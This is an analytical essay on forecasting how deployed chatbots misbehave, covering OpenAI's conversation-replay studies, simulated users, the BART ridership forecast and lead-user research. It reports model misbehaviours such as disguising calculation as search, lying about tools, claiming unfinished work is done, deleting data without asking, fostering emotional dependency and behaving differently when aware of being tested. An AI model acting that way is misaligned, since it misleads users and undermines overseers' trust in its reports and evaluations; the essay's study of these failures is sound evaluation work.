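They began by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations were then the same as in real use, so any gap between the replayed rate and the real one had to come from the simulated environment. They call this the environment error. Next they compared two replays, both with GPT-5.4 writing the replies, one using GPT-5.2's conversations and the other GPT-5.4's. The environment was the same in both, so the gap had to come from the conversations. Written as *r*(X → Y), with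 the replying model first, the total error is the product of two ratios:

*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4 → 5.4)]

total error = environment error × conversation error

The two errors can cancel. If a faulty search tool doubles the rate of some misbehaviour and outdated conversations halve it, the forecast will be exactly right. A perfect environment would leave only the conversation error. Williams and colleagues therefore say that their worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 in a perfect environment, since that was the largest conversation error for any of the 20 misbehaviours. With the environment they had, their worst forecast was off by a factor of 21.

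That forecast concerned calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents this to the user as a search. The researchers attribute most of the error to the environment. They suspect the main fault was generating the replies with different software from that used to serve real users, and they say they have since fixed it. OpenAI calls the overall pattern good news because it expects a simulation to be easier to fix than a forecast of what users will do.

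The repairs had not removed the problem by the next release, GPT-5.6. According to that model's system card, which reports its safety tests, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5 and still found a median environment error of 1.5 times. Some of the gaps were too large to be due to chance. OpenAI had also changed the simulation too much to fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, so the release added no test of forecasts made in advance.

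The figure of 2.5 times is the study's most direct evidence on changed use, and it is fairly reassuring. In the earlier hypothetical example, where a new use took up 2% of traffic and tripled the rate of misbehaviour, the conversation error would have been about 3. GPT-5.4 showed no error that large, at least among the misbehaviours the researchers tracked.

But the conversation error doesn't measure only how much users adapted. GPT-5.4's conversations contain its own earlier replies as well as the users' messages, so the error also reflects what the model had already said. It reflects changes in the season and the news too, since the GPT-5.2 conversations come from December and January and the GPT-5.4 ones from March. Any of these could hide a change in users' behaviour or be mistaken for one. Researchers would have to give comparable people different models to isolate the effect of users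 adapting, as in the image-prompt experiment described in a later section.

It matters more that the researchers measured GPT-5.4's real rates only 7 to 21 days after its release. That is long enough for people to notice that a model is faster or more talkative, but perhaps not for them to work out a new way of doing their jobs and teach it to colleagues. If people adapt slowly, as Lucas thought they usually do, a two-week window will make recent conversations look like a better guide than they are. A developer that releases a new model every few months may care mainly about those weeks, but habits formed later will shape how people use the model after that.

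### The rise in emotional reliance

Users' adaptation seems most likely to matter for emotional reliance, a category covering replies that encourage harmful dependency on the model or manipulate the user's relationship with it. Replay forecast 10.6 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 32.1, three times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 12.6, so replay predicted a small fall, but the rate rose sharply.

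Williams and colleagues give these figures in an appendix and name no cause for the increase. Even if people became more attached to GPT-5.4 and brought it more intimate conversations, that would not explain the whole increase. In the error analysis, no conversation error was larger than about 2.5 times, so different conversations could have raised the rate from 10.6 to about 26 at most. The environment must account for the rest, and it could account for the whole increase.

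Even the part due to changed conversations may have started with the model rather than the users. GPT-5.4 might have been slightly warmer in its early replies, users might have responded more warmly, and a later reply might then have been inappropriate. Replay would miss this because it uses GPT-5.2's early replies. The case is therefore only weak evidence that users adapted.

### Conversations from 2023

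If use changed quickly, conversations from several years ago should be nearly useless for forecasting. OpenAI tested this with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations recorded between April 2023 and May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 of these conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies.

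Estimates from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. Two or three years of change in what people ask, during which the models improved greatly, therefore made the average error about 1.4 times as large. WildChat was less useful for comparing models. Comparisons based on it were right about which of two models behaved better about 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

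Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models. The old conversations even brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to that in real use. Nobody in 2023 could have been asking for this behaviour, because it first appeared with GPT-5.1. An old request could still reveal it because the fault was in how the new model answered. This supports the optimistic view, since a developer can find a new kind of misbehaviour without first discovering a new kind of use.

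The exceptions are equally consistent with the pessimistic view. Sheahan and Carroll identified six misbehaviours most closely connected with agentic work, in which a model uses tools and carries out long tasks. These include lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that is incomplete. The forecasts for these six were much worse than for the others. WildChat contains little agentic work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

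Sheahan and Carroll report that the errors were about 37 times larger, which is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 times that they report for a group of eight misbehaviours including all six. They may have calculated the two figures differently. The direction of the finding is more believable than its size. It makes sense because agentic work is where use has moved furthest from the chats of 2023.

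An average error of a factor of 2.44 can therefore hide a lot of change. People still ask for letters, recipes and explanations, and old requests work nearly as well as new ones for misbehaviours that arise in such conversations. The age of the requests matters much more for misbehaviours that depend on a new way of working. The optimistic view holds only if most of the misbehaviours a developer worries about arise in the familiar kinds of conversation.

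### Changes between releases

Williams and colleagues also tracked misbehaviour rates weekly while a single model was in service. For a typical misbehaviour, the rate varied more within one release than it changed from one release to the next. A new release therefore seems to be a less important break than the arguments about adaptation imply. But for the quarter of misbehaviours that varied most, the rate changed more between models than it varied within either one.

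Some of the weekly variation could come from changes OpenAI makes to its products between releases, including changes to the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. The researchers say these changes confound the comparison. Some could also come from users who were still discovering what the model could do. If so, usage would change gradually after a release, and comparing the weeks just before and after would miss most of the change. The analysis leaves out GPT-5.4, for which the researchers had only two weeks of data.

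The practical lesson is to replay the newest conversations available. The team had sampled from long periods, hoping to even out seasonal effects, but concluded that the most recent traffic would probably have been better. Using recent traffic helps with a gradual change in use, but it cannot help with a change that begins on the day of the release.

### Replaying coding sessions

OpenAI has also tried replay on the kind of work that WildChat lacks. Williams and colleagues took about 120,000 sessions in which the company's own staff had used GPT-5.4 in Codex, its coding agent, and replayed them with GPT-5.5. A single session can involve hundreds of actions, such as reading files, running programs and contacting other computers. The researchers had another language model simulate the response to each action, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems might cause the damage they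 wanted to forecast.

To make these responses realistic, the researchers gave the simulating model a copy of the code as it stood at the time, the record of the original session, a database of past actions and responses, and read-only access to some network services. They showed a judge, also a language model, the real and simulated versions of the same session and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, where 50% would mean the judge could not tell them apart. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones.

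These results are impressive for the environment half of the problem, but they are weaker evidence about how use will change, because the simulation still uses the requests that staff wrote for GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues also note that the original record is less useful when the new model approaches the task very differently. A simulator that fills in gaps around what the old model did will be least reliable when the new model does something the old one could not, which is also when users have most reason to change their habits.

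OpenAI has since relied on more than old sessions. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that some of the replayed sessions came from staff who were already using an unfinished version of GPT-5.5. The company did the same before releasing GPT-5.6. This is a sensible way to capture early changes in behaviour, but it works because people had already tried the new model, so it isn't evidence that conversations with the old model are enough.

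The GPT-5.6 replay correctly indicated that the model would more often take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its staff's real use. The company suspects that the increase came partly from the model's greater persistence, especially on the highest-effort settings, which its staff use a lot. People who choose other settings might see a smaller increase, and OpenAI warns against reading these results as a direct measure of safety outside the company.

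A later replay shows how the method can lose realism as models improve. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and a GPT-5.6 model. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of the older model's. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for the older model and 0.76% in the original sessions. The gap in misbehaviour remained after excluding runs in which either model showed such awareness, so Astra probably did behave better. Still, replay's advantage of looking just like real use was much weaker here than with GPT-5.2.

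The same document contains a small sign that use had changed. Models reasoned about how they would be graded or monitored more often in these replays than in those for GPT-5.6, and OpenAI interprets this as a shift in the conversations themselves between the two releases.

### Rare failures and missing traffic

In the main study, the team also looked for misbehaviours not on its list. It predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in GPT-5.4's real traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more, and found none.

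The threshold follows from the size of the sample. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would catch any new misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations, and that there would be at most ten new kinds. They wanted no more than a 5% chance of missing any of them, which allows a 0.5% chance for each. The threshold is therefore the rate *θ* at which

P(fewer than 10 cases in 700,000) = 0.5%

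A misbehaviour that should appear 20 times on average has about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Twenty cases in 700,000 is about one in 35,000.

It is difficult to check the assumption that the search catches everything that appears ten times. The main evidence is retrospective. The researchers found that the same kind of search, run on replayed conversations, would have caught calculator hacking, a fairly common behaviour, before the release of GPT-5.1.

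The finding also concerns real conversations after release, so it doesn't show that replay could have found every failure beforehand. OpenAI says that its replays cannot be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million, which is why the company still uses testers who try to provoke rare and serious failures. People may also have found new uses for GPT-5.4 even though the search found no new misbehaviour, because it would not have detected a use in which the model behaved well or misbehaved in a familiar way.

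The threshold applies only to the traffic the researchers sampled. They left out business accounts, coding sessions in Codex, OpenAI's own staff, and traffic from the API, which outside developers use to build the model into their own products. They also left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A failure could be common in any of this excluded traffic and never appear in the 700,000 conversations.

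Much of the missing traffic comes from settings where a more capable model would be likely to change how people work. If the programmer from the earlier example moves from ChatGPT to Codex to let the model work on her whole codebase, she disappears from the sample. The remaining conversations could look stable because the people who changed most had left. The separate coding replay covers Codex, but only as used by OpenAI's staff, who are probably among the quickest to adopt a new model.

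Replay also stops after one reply, before the user can react. Williams and colleagues found in early experiments that simulating more turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts. That result is plausible for misbehaviours that a grader can recognise in a single reply. It is less reassuring about dependency or long projects, where the user's reaction to one reply shapes the next request. A developer would need a simulated user that can respond to the new model to follow those.

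The researchers also warn that their results are not evidence that replay would withstand "step-changes in model affordances", meaning sudden additions to what a model lets people do. All four models in the main study were chatbots of the same series, and the longest gap between two of them was about three months. The conversation error would show that a release was too big a step for replay, but developers can calculate it only from the new model's own traffic, after people have started using it. They therefore can't use it to decide before a release whether to set replay aside.

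## The view that simulated users can be built to adapt

People who build user simulators try to continue a conversation past the single reply where replay stops. They model what a user wants instead of reusing what she typed. For example, they might instruct a simulator to act as a programmer who wants a bug fixed, dislikes large rewrites and runs the tests before accepting anything. The simulator can then reply in her place to any model, even one that did not exist when her conversation was recorded.

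Lucas had suggested fixing economic models in a similar way, by basing them on people's aims and expectations. In the same decade, another economist used this approach to forecast how many people would ride a railway that had not yet opened.

### A railway that nobody had ridden

In the early 1970s, engineers were building the Bay Area Rapid Transit railway, or BART, around San Francisco. Planners usually forecast traffic with gravity models, which divide a city into zones and assume that more people travel between two zones if the zones are large and the journey is quick. These models were of little use to a city adding a new kind of transport. In *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, McFadden (2002) recalls proposing in 1971 to model individual travellers instead. His team surveyed people in 1972 and 1973, and interviewed the 1973 group again in 1975, when the trains were running.

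The model treats each way of getting to work as a bundle of features, such as its cost, the minutes of walking and the minutes on board. Each option *i* gets a score, *V*, which is the sum of its features multiplied by weights. The chance that a person chooses it is

*P*(*i*) = exp(*V*_i) / Σ exp(*V*_j)

where the sum covers every option open to that person. Kenneth Train, who worked on the project, gives the weights. Train (1977), in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test*, estimated them from 771 workers who could drive alone, share a car, walk to a bus or drive to a bus. Each minute of walking lowered an option's score by 0.0689, and each minute on a bus lowered it by 0.0259. Ten extra minutes of walking a day therefore halved the odds of choosing an option over any other, while ten extra minutes on the bus cut them by about 23%. To include a railway that nobody had ridden, the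 team worked out BART's fares, times and connections and added it to the list of options.

The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of trips to work. McFadden reports that his model predicted 6.3% and that the real share in 1975 was 6.2%.

He adds that the team was partly right for the wrong reasons, because it overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport. Train reports that the model predicted 7.5% of commuters would walk to a BART station, but only 0.6% did (four people in the sample). With walkers included, the model forecast a total BART share of 12.3%, and the actual share was 6.8%. Train then removed the walking option from the calculation, along with the four people who had chosen it.

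| Way of getting to work | Forecast, all options | Real share | Forecast, without walking to BART | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Sharing a car | 21.0% | 21.6% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 13.6% | 12.1% | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART | 12.3% | 6.8% | 6.3% | 6.2% |

In every row, the last two columns match the figures McFadden published. His famous result therefore seems to depend on leaving out an error that nobody could have identified before the trains ran. The full forecast was nearly twice the real share, though still closer to it than the official forecast.

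One possible cause that Train examined was the formula's assumption that a new option leaves the ratio between any two old ones unchanged. If three people drive for every one who takes the bus, the model keeps that ratio after the railway opens, even though trains might attract mostly bus passengers. But two other models without this assumption still overestimated the use of public transport by 35% and 22%, compared with 37% for the original, so the assumption was probably not the main fault. The team had also assumed that walking to BART would be like walking to a bus. When Train refitted the model to data from after the opening, he found that people avoided walking to BART more than times and fares could explain, so it seems to have had some drawback that the team had not measured. He points out that researchers cannot use old data to estimate how much people value a feature that no earlier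 option had.

This is a smaller version of the overlap problem, and it would affect simulated chatbot users too. Old conversations can show how much people dislike waiting or repeating themselves, but if no earlier model could work unsupervised for a day, they reveal much less about how people would feel about letting a model do that.

McFadden's team also knew that commuters would use the railway to get to work. People were already making that trip, and the team could list every way of making it. A chatbot developer who wants to predict new uses has no such list.

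### Shoppers with a bad assistant

Meshi and Goldman tested whether simulated users can respond to an unfamiliar chatbot. They collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes and shoes. About a fifth of the shopping tasks went to a deliberately bad assistant, which misread keywords, focused on trivial details and searched with incomplete information about the products. Participants' average frustration score was 0.16 with the bad assistant and 0.06 with the good one.

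The researchers then ran a test they call counterfactual validation, in which they built simulators using only conversations with the good assistant and had them talk to the bad one. Real people had used both assistants, so the team could check whether the simulated shoppers changed their behavior as people had. One simulator looked up three similar human conversations before writing each message, and another was a version of Google's Gemini that the team had trained further on human conversations. Both became more frustrated with the bad assistant, asked more clarifying questions and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had. A third simulator, which relied on written instructions alone, matched the human changes less closely.

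Developers mostly release models that they expect to be better than the last, so the opposite test, from a bad assistant to a better one, is more relevant to them. Meshi and Goldman ran it only with the simulator that looked up conversations, because they had too few conversations with the bad assistant to train the other simulator. In this test, too, the simulator's behavior changed in the same direction as that of human users.

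The simulated shoppers reacted in roughly the right way but did not sound like people. A classifier trained to tell simulated conversations from human ones was right 99% of the time. On its scale, where 1 means certainly human, the simulated conversations averaged 0.004. Even a program that looked only at words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time.

How much this matters depends on what the developer wants to predict. Unnatural wording may do little harm if the question is whether users will give up on a slow assistant. It is more serious if the model under test can recognise a simulated user and behaves better as a result. Replayed conversations largely avoided that problem with GPT-5.2. But a classifier trained on thousands of examples is better at spotting simulated users than most chatbots are. A language model without that training told people from simulators only 57% of the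 time, little better than guessing.

The frustration scores for the simulated shoppers also need some caution because they are a language model's estimates. Meshi and Goldman found that the model's estimates were only weakly related to the frustration that individual participants reported, although the model got the direction of the average difference between the assistants right. People who read the conversations were no better at estimating frustration.

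The bad assistant was unfamiliar to the simulators, but it provided the same service at a lower quality and gave shoppers nothing new to do. The result is encouraging for predicting how users react to a change in quality, but Meshi and Goldman warn that they tested only one kind of change, in one kind of shop.

### Rebuilding a programmer's aims

Coding is a harder case, because two models can take completely different routes through the same job. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, describe a simulator that turns a recorded coding session into a model of what the programmer wanted. It has three parts:

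- Intents are the results or information the programmer wanted, such as a repaired login page.
- Criteria are what she needed to see before she was satisfied, for example that the repair didn't work by skipping a failing test.
- Conditions are what led her to raise or drop an intent. She might ask for a new test only once the repair works.

After each turn by the new coding model, a language model checks the new model's actions against the criteria and conditions. The simulator then updates its record of which requests are waiting, which it has already made and which no longer apply, and writes the programmer's next message in the style of her real ones. If the real programmer objected when the old model saved its changes too early, the simulated programmer raises that objection only if the new model also saves too early.

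Kim and colleagues couldn't check these objections directly, because nobody knows what the real programmer would have said to a different model. They looked instead for things the old model had done that she had pushed back on. They then ran each of 89 sessions with two versions of a coding agent, one with instructions to avoid those actions and one with instructions to repeat them. A good simulated programmer should be easier to satisfy when the agent avoids them. The score for each run was

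score = *s* × (*n*_real + 1) / (*n*_sim + 1)

where *s* is the share of the programmer's goals that the agent met, and *n* is the number of messages the real or simulated programmer sent after the opening request. An agent that met 80% of the goals would score 0.8 if the simulated programmer needed five messages, like the real one, but only 0.6 if she needed seven.

The agent that avoided the disliked actions won 66.3% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean the simulated programmer made no distinction. It did better on 52 tasks and worse on 23. With three other simulators, the figure was between 50.6% and 55.6%, too close to 50% to rule out chance. One of these simulators used a script of the programmer's recorded messages. When the agent departed from the recorded session, the script often contained no suitable message, and the simulated programmer mostly just told the agent to carry on.

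The 66.3% shows that the simulated programmer usually rewarded an agent for avoiding known annoyances. This is a weaker result than if 66.3% of its replies had matched a real person's. The researchers took those annoyances from the same recordings they used to build the simulator, so the test provides little evidence of how the simulated programmer would react to something the real one had never seen.

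They did make two comparisons with real people. In one, they used the simulator to rank five coding models and compared the result with a ranking based on real users' sessions. The two rankings agreed on the order of nine of the ten pairs, one more than when the simulator with the script was used. In the other, 16 programmers read simulated versions of their own sessions and marked 49% of the simulated messages as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them.

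Each simulated session begins with the programmer's real request, and the simulated programmer can later ask only for things the real one asked for in the recording. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a new model might have led the real programmer to ask for something else. In their error analysis, they count requests for extra work as mistakes, and they found at least one in 52% of the simulated sessions. Counting these as mistakes makes sense for comparing models on the same job. But if a better model led programmers to give it more ambitious work, this simulator could not show the change, and by the same standard they would have to count the more ambitious requests as mistakes in any simulator that did.

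### Simulated customers who are too easy

Adaptation is of limited use if the simulated users are unlike real users from the start. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compares 31 simulators with 451 people who played customers of an airline or a shop. The people and the simulators worked from the same set of 165 written tasks, such as changing a booking, and dealt with the same customer-service agent.

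They scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely its behaviour, results and ratings of the agent resembled people's. The best simulator scored 76.0, compared with 92.7 when groups of people were compared with one another.

Most of the simulators were too helpful. They tended to volunteer every detail in the first message, stay polite, and quietly try something else when the agent made a mistake. In one simulator, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, 49% of messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of the human customers' messages, and 1% were short, compared with 29%. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks for people but up to 77.8% for simulated customers.

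This matters for forecasting misbehaviour because a model may be more likely to bluff when a customer is vague or losing patience. Simulated customers who never get annoyed would make such failures look rarer than they are. When the researchers rewrote one simulator's instructions to correct the faults they had found, some features became more human, but the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

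Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate with simulated customers can be too low on some tasks and too high on others. They chose 18 shopping tasks on which that rate ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, with an average of 50%. With Americans as the customers, the average was fairly close, at 45.2%. But the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, and only 39% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

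Part of the gap on the hardest tasks may be chance. Seshadri and colleagues measured simulated success from five attempts, and an agent that completes a task one time in five will fail all five attempts about a third of the time. Chance is less likely to explain the differences between groups of people. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulation predicted its success less accurately for the second group. When the researchers changed only the language model that played the customer, the agent's success rate on the full set of shopping tasks varied from 67.0% to 75.9%.

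If switching the model behind the simulated users moves a result by nine points, a smaller change after an upgrade could easily come from the simulator rather than the upgrade. Running several simulators would help expose this, but they could share a fault, as most of the 31 simulators did with politeness.

### Models trained to be users

Chatbots may make poor simulated users because their developers train them to be helpful and clear. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that, among ordinary chatbots, better assistants were worse at simulating users. They used about 344,000 conversations from WildChat to train a model called UserLM to write the user's messages, given a short summary of what the user wanted. UserLM also learned when to end a conversation, whereas ordinary chatbots playing users seldom end one.

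A GPT-4o assistant solved 74.6% of a set of coding and mathematics problems when GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower figure as more realistic. They may be right, but a simulated user can also make an assistant fail by forgetting part of the task. In the comparison with 451 people, UserLM resembled them less than GPT-4o did overall, and the agent did worse with UserLM than with real customers. The researchers who ran that comparison blamed UserLM's difficulty in following complicated instructions.

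*Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix this with a simulator called UserLM-2.0. The team rewarded the simulator for conveying everything in its instructions and for fooling a detector of simulated users. They had to retrain the detector regularly, because when they left it unchanged, the simulator soon learned to fool it by sending fewer, longer messages.

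Gul and colleagues count a simulated conversation as valid if it covers at least 80% of the task, ends properly, avoids some basic faults, and at least one of three detectors classifies it as real. UserLM-2.0 met this standard 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator and 80.2% for real conversations. Its rate fell as tasks became more complicated, from 91% for tasks with one piece of information to convey to 13% for tasks with seven. Gul and colleagues also trained and tested it with only one assistant, so they have not shown that it would respond realistically to a much better one.

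Some evidence suggests that simulators trained on real users capture something useful about them. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users and asked 283 people to compare the results. People preferred the copy trained with a WildChat-based simulator to the original 58% of the time. They preferred a copy trained with an ordinary chatbot playing the user 51% of the time, which is no clear improvement. The more lifelike simulated user produced an assistant that people liked better, but they were using it for familiar kinds of conversation, so the result doesn't show that the simulator could predict new ones.

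### Reacting to a system and finding a purpose for it

Researchers supplied the simulated user's purpose in all of these tests. The shoppers had to find shoes, the airline customers had to change bookings, and UserLM received a summary of what a real person had wanted. The tests therefore measured how well the simulators pursued a given purpose when the other side of the conversation changed, not whether they could come up with a purpose that no earlier user had.

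Some of the training discourages simulated users from adapting. In one test of UserLM, the simulated user asks who sang a particular song. The assistant says it isn't sure and suggests exploring unusual musical instruments instead. The simulator gets credit for refusing and returning to its question. A developer comparing assistants on a fixed task needs simulated users to stay on that task. But a real person who accepts an unexpected suggestion may discover that a chatbot can do something she had never thought to ask for.

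A simulator can also run without a stated purpose. Naous and colleagues trained some versions of their model to begin a conversation this way, as a WildChat user might. The purposes then come from what the model learned in training, mostly from people using the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, so a developer would get new wording for old kinds of request.

In the rate formula, these simulators mainly help with *m*, the chance of misbehaviour in a situation, by letting a developer measure it over a whole conversation instead of one reply. They help much less with *w*, the share of use that each situation will have, because the conversation begins after somebody has decided what to use the model for. McFadden's method did forecast shares, and a developer could borrow it by having simulated workers choose between a new model, an old one and doing the job themselves. That might give a reasonable estimate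 of how quickly programmers would move from pasting in functions to handing over whole codebases, but the method would still need a list of jobs to choose from.

The case for adaptive simulators is therefore strongest when people have an old goal and a new way to pursue it. Some uses that seem new fit this description. People wanted to sell dubious medicine before GPT-3 made it easier, and to chat with distant friends before the telephone did. A developer who gave simulated users a wide range of human goals, including criminal ones, might anticipate many uses missing from the logs. But the simulators in these tests had only the goals that researchers had written down or found in recordings.

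### Asking a language model for new uses

A language model can help fill in the missing goals. The developer describes the new capability to the language model, asks for several hundred things people might do with that capability, and tests the new model on each. This takes little effort, and the developer can use the results to prepare safeguards even if nobody knows how common each use will be.

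A simulated community like those of Park and colleagues can also suggest uses. A long enough list of plausible uses will contain nearly every use that later appears, so a list from either method helps only if the real uses are near the top or the list is short enough to test. Expert opinion is a weak substitute for waiting to see what people do, because experts may reject the strangest real uses and approve sensible ones that nobody adopts.

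Simulated communities may overstate rates of adoption. Their members might take up one another's ideas too readily, just as the simulated customers in the human comparison were too cooperative. A use that real people would have ignored could then spread through the whole community.

### A test with dated data

Researchers could test whether simulators can anticipate new uses by studying a capability that has already been released. They would build a simulator using only data from before the capability's release, give the simulated users the capability, and compare what they do with it to what real users did in the months after the release.

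The researchers should decide in advance what counts as a new use, so that a vague prediction can't be counted as correct, and they should score each use separately. The hypothetical forecast below gives cases of misbehaviour per 100,000 conversations for four uses that were absent before a release.

| Use | Forecast share | Real share | Chance of misbehaviour | Forecast cases | Real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
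| A | 0.5% | 2% | 1% | 5 | 20 |
| B | 0% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 5 | 5 |
| D | 3% | 0% | 0.5% | 15 | 0 |
| All new uses | 3.6% | 2.6% | | 25 | 26 |

The total is almost exactly right, but only because the forecast predicted use D, which never appeared, and underestimated a real use by about as much. A developer who relied on this forecast would have spent most of her effort on use D. The BART forecast shows how easily an accurate total can distract people from such errors.

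A test would also need to compare the simulator with other forecasts. One could be that no new uses will appear, and another could extend the recent growth of rare uses. A third could be a list of expected uses from experienced users who had received only a description of the capability. If the simulator did no better than these forecasts, its main advantage would be its lower price.

Some of the material for such a test exists. Suh and colleagues trained one simulator on WildChat conversations, which end in May 2024, and a second on conversations from a different period with different assistants. They used the second to check how well their assistants performed with unfamiliar simulated users. Researchers could instead identify purposes that were common only in the later conversations and check whether a simulator trained on the earlier ones ever produces them.

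But a simulator learns from its underlying language model's training data as well as from the conversations its builders choose. Suh and colleagues built both of their simulators on Qwen2.5, a model released in September 2024, whose training data may describe things people did with chatbots after the earlier conversations ended. A simulator that "predicted" those uses might only be reproducing them from that data. Changing the names of products wouldn't prevent this, because the model could still recognise the capability from its description.

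A stricter test would use a language model whose training ended before anyone announced the capability. Developers often train a model further after its main training, so the researchers would have to check the cutoff by asking the model about later events. They would also need to keep the people who write the simulator's instructions from steering it, perhaps unintentionally, towards uses they already know about. Even then, a failure would be hard to interpret, because a model old enough to qualify might be much worse than a current one at coming up with uses.

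Registering forecasts before the next release would avoid both problems. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour and could do the same for new uses. It could use the best simulator available, which could not have been trained on data about how people used the unreleased model. Researchers would then have to wait several months for people to work out what the model was good for. They would also need to repeat the test over several releases, including some that led to few new uses, because a simulator that always predicts many new uses will sometimes be right.

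## The view that small groups of real users must test first

In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a few hundred or a few thousand people, watches what they do with it, and widens access step by step. Supporters of this approach accept that old conversations can't reveal new uses. They doubt that simulated users can either, because a simulated user gets its purposes from instructions or training data, while a real person has her own. They think real people have to find out what the model is good for, but that a small group should do so first, because a failure in a small trial does far less damage than one that reaches hundreds of millions of people.

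A trial also gives the developer real examples of the new use, which eases the overlap problem. If the use will make up 2% of traffic and the trial users behave like everyone else, 10,000 trial conversations will contain about 200 examples. At a misbehaviour rate of 1%, those would include only about two failures, too few to estimate the rate reliably. The developer could get a better estimate by having the model answer each of the 200 requests fifty times.

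This view assumes that trial users behave like everyone else. That is doubtful, because the best-known theory of how to choose trial users recommends deliberately picking atypical people.

### Lead users

Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, set out the theory in *Lead Users* (1986). He thought companies learned little about new products by asking typical customers, because those customers think in terms of the products they already have. He proposed asking lead users, who already have a need that most of the market will have months or years later, and who would benefit greatly from meeting it. Because they stand to gain so much, they often improvise a solution before a manufacturer offers one, and a company can then study a working solution instead of a description of what users want.

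Mackay's lead users at MIT were the people with the most technical skill. Von Hippel defines lead users by need, so a lead user for a chatbot might be an archivist who has 40,000 badly labelled photographs and can't program. Lead users may also work in another field. In one of von Hippel's examples, a car maker looking for better brakes might learn from aircraft engineers, who had to stop heavy machines without skidding long before drivers expected the same of cars.

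Such people are rare, so a random sample will include few of them. *Searching for Lead User Innovations*, a chapter by von Hippel, describes a search method called pyramiding. The researcher asks someone with a strong interest in a subject to name a person who knows more, then asks that person the same question, and so on. In experiments, pyramiding often found well-informed people much more efficiently than screening a large group.

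Lead users help with forecasting only if other people later want the same things. Glen Urban and von Hippel tested this in *Lead User Analyses for the Development of New Industrial Products* (1988), using software for designing circuit boards. Most of the lead users they identified had built or modified their own software, and almost none of the other users had. The researchers worked with a few lead users to design a new product, then described it to a wider sample of users, who strongly preferred it to the products on sale. This is some evidence that a few lead users can represent users more broadly, although the wider sample judged only a description and didn't have to pay for the product.

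The larger test took place at 3M, an American manufacturer whose products include tapes and medical supplies. In *Performance Assessment of the Lead User Idea-Generation Process for New Product Development*, Lilien, Morrison and colleagues (2002) compared five product ideas from lead-user projects with 42 from 3M's ordinary methods. All 47 came from the same five divisions in roughly the same period, and managers had agreed to fund all of them. The researchers collected ratings and sales forecasts from the staff involved, then reduced the sales figures because such forecasts tend to be too high.

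| Average per idea | Lead-user projects (5) | Ordinary projects (42) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast sales in fifth year | $146 million | $18 million |
| Forecast market share in fifth year | 68% | 33% |
| Novelty compared with competitors (out of 10) | 9.6 | 6.8 |
| Newness of the customer need (out of 10) | 8.3 | 5.3 |

The eightfold difference in sales, the result people usually quote, is a difference between forecasts. If the forecasts were right, the five lead-user ideas would bring in about as much as the other 42 put together. But the forecasters knew which method they had used and may have been enthusiastic about it. Nobody assigned projects to methods at random, so the lead-user teams may have been more ambitious from the start. With only five lead-user ideas, cutting one forecast by $100 million would lower their average by $20 million. Two of the researchers also had a stake in the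 result. Von Hippel had originated the theory, and Mary Sonnack, a 3M scientist, had helped turn pyramiding into an industrial process.

A more basic difficulty for a chatbot developer is that the 3M study measured whether lead users inspire promising products. A developer assessing safety wants to know what the public will do, including things no company would want to sell. The rating for the newness of the need is probably the most relevant line in the table, since it suggests that lead users pointed 3M towards needs its ordinary research had missed.

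### Claude Code

Something close to von Hippel's pattern occurred at the AI company Anthropic with Claude Code, a program that lets one of Anthropic's models read files, run commands and make changes on the user's computer. Anthropic made it for programmers, and it originally ran in a terminal, a text window for typing commands. Within a year people were using it to do their taxes.

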